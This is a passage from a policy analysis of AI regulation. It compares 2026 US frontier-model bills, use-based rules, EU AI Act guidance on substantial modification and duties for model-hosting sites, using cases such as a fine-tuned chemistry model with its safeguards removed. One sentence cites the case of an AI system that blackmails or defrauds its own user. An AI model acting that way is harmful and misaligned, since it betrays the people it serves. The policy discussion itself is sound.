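The main American bills of 2026 combine rules on companies with rules on models. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan, among others, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements vary with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Franklin said the bill covered only the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws.

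Three serious bills existed by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws, whereas the sponsors of the July version of the FRONTIER Act had wanted uniform national standards.

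The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

All three bills focus on the companies that build the most advanced models, so their effect on modified models will depend on how they define "developer" and "new model". If every fine-tuned version of an approved model needed its own approval, the chemistry firm would have to apply, but a vast number of harmless modifiers would too. If no fine-tuned version needed its own approval, a firm could remove an approved model's safeguards the day after its release.

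The safety margin that Williams and colleagues describe is a compromise. The developer could seek approval for a model together with a stated range of modifications, and only modifiers who went outside that range would need separate approval. When deciding whether to approve the release of an open model, the regulator would have to assume that somebody would remove the safeguards.

Under a liability rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act, if an AI agent damages somebody's computer system after a customer has fine-tuned the underlying model, the original developer and the customer will each blame the other. Testing the original and fine-tuned models side by side, as Hacker and Holweg propose, would give a court better evidence than either company's account.

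The White House is considering another way to govern developers, which an analysis published by Lawfare describes as a self-regulatory organisation. Its rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law, subject to appeal to a federal supervisor and then to the courts. It could update technical rules faster than Congress, but would have no obvious authority over the chemistry firm unless membership also covered people who modify frontier models.

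### Rules on uses alone

A regulator could instead ignore the model's history and regulate only how people use it. Wang and colleagues come close to this view, as does the White House's legislative framework of March 2026.

The repurposed assistant is the strongest argument for this approach. An unfair ranking harms an applicant in the same way whichever product produced it, and the employer would have the same duties from the first ranking onwards whether it had bought a specialist tool, fine-tuned a model or typed a prompt into a chatbot. Nobody would have to decide whether the vendor's silence about recruitment amounted to an intended purpose, or whether a model was new.

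Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users would have to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find difficult. Companies might respond by leaving every decision about AI to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that general-purpose technologies usually spread best when many people can experiment with them. This is a good argument against broad rules like those in the Texas bill HB 1709, but it is weaker against rules limited to a short list of serious decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that assessments may be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims.

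Rules on use would do little about the chemistry model. The paint manufacturers would use it lawfully, and the firm would have no duty arising from having made it dangerous. If somebody used it to make a weapon, criminal law would apply with or without those rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of an AI system that blackmails or defrauds its own user, where putting the duty on the user makes no sense.

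### Criteria, examples and change plans

Schnurr would keep the AI Act as it is and make its concept of substantial modification easier to apply. The Commission's guidance would sort changes into four groups:

- changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or a new type of data;
- changes to the surrounding system, such as new tools or system prompts;
- changes to safeguards, such as output filters;
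- changes in the organisation, such as who oversees the system.

For each group, the guidance would give criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance, with numerical limits where feasible. It would also list examples of substantial and non-substantial changes, alongside the change plans that the Act already allows. Schnurr wants the guidance to be usable by engineers as well as lawyers, because engineers make most of the changes.

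This proposal is the easiest to adopt because it needs no new legislation. A product team could check an update against the lists in an afternoon. The lists would also cover a new system prompt or a weaker filter, which a compute threshold does not capture. But the examples would become outdated quickly because products change every few months, and companies may treat anything missing from the lists as permitted. Schnurr recognises the risk of outdated examples and asks for guidance flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

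The more basic limitation is that the method compares a changed system with the one its provider originally assessed and, as Schnurr acknowledges, general-purpose systems have usually had no such assessment. The chemistry model's use is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so neither the examples nor the change plans would apply to it.

For a repurposed assistant, Schnurr would consider how much the AI system contributes to the high-risk decision, which is a great deal when it ranks applicants and very little when it translates a reference letter. This separates the cases better than asking whether the company meant to change the product's purpose, which may be impossible to establish when people's use of it changes gradually.

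### Who would owe what

| Proposal | Chemistry model | Repurposed assistant | Downloaded model | Handles worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker and Holweg | The firm, if its scan reveals the danger | The employer | The stranger; the developer for faults in the original | Downloaded model |
| Williams and colleagues | The developer before release; the firm if it had reason to expect the danger | Nobody | The developer before release; the stranger, if anyone can identify them | Repurposed assistant |
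| Ball and Ramakrishnan | The developer, if large | Nobody | The developer, if large | Repurposed assistant |
| Rules on uses alone | Only somebody who misuses it | The employer | Whoever uses it for a regulated purpose | Chemistry model |
| Schnurr | Nobody | The employer, if the assistant contributes enough to the decision | Nobody, unless the service is high-risk | Chemistry model |

The proposals are compatible, since the employer can have a duty for ranking applicants while the developer has a duty to test what fine-tuning could do, but no single proposal assigns both. For the chemistry model, both the developer and the firm that modified it need to act, because the developer can discover the general danger in advance but only the firm knows what data it used.

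### The companies that host models

Downloaded models remain hard to regulate even if a legislature combines all five proposals. The developer can act only before release, and a stranger who downloads the model will not run a scan or register. But many modified models reach the public through a site that stores them or a company that runs them, and that site or company may be able to act.

Hacker and Holweg would extend duties like those in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to services that host AI models and applications. These services would have to let people report harm, publish information about how they respond and, in some cases, moderate content. Williams and colleagues also name model hubs and hosting companies as candidates for regulation but leave the question to further research.

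No hosting site could thoroughly test 900,000 models, so a duty to respond to reports is more realistic than a duty to check every model in advance. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2013, when it held that Google did not have to screen its automatic search suggestions beforehand but had to act once it learned that one violated somebody's rights. A similar rule could require a hosting site to remove a model after a credible report that somebody had trained it to explain how to make weapons.

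Removing the dangerous version from the site would make it harder for most people to find, but determined people could still exchange the file privately or run it on their own computers. The site's records might also help the authorities identify who uploaded it.
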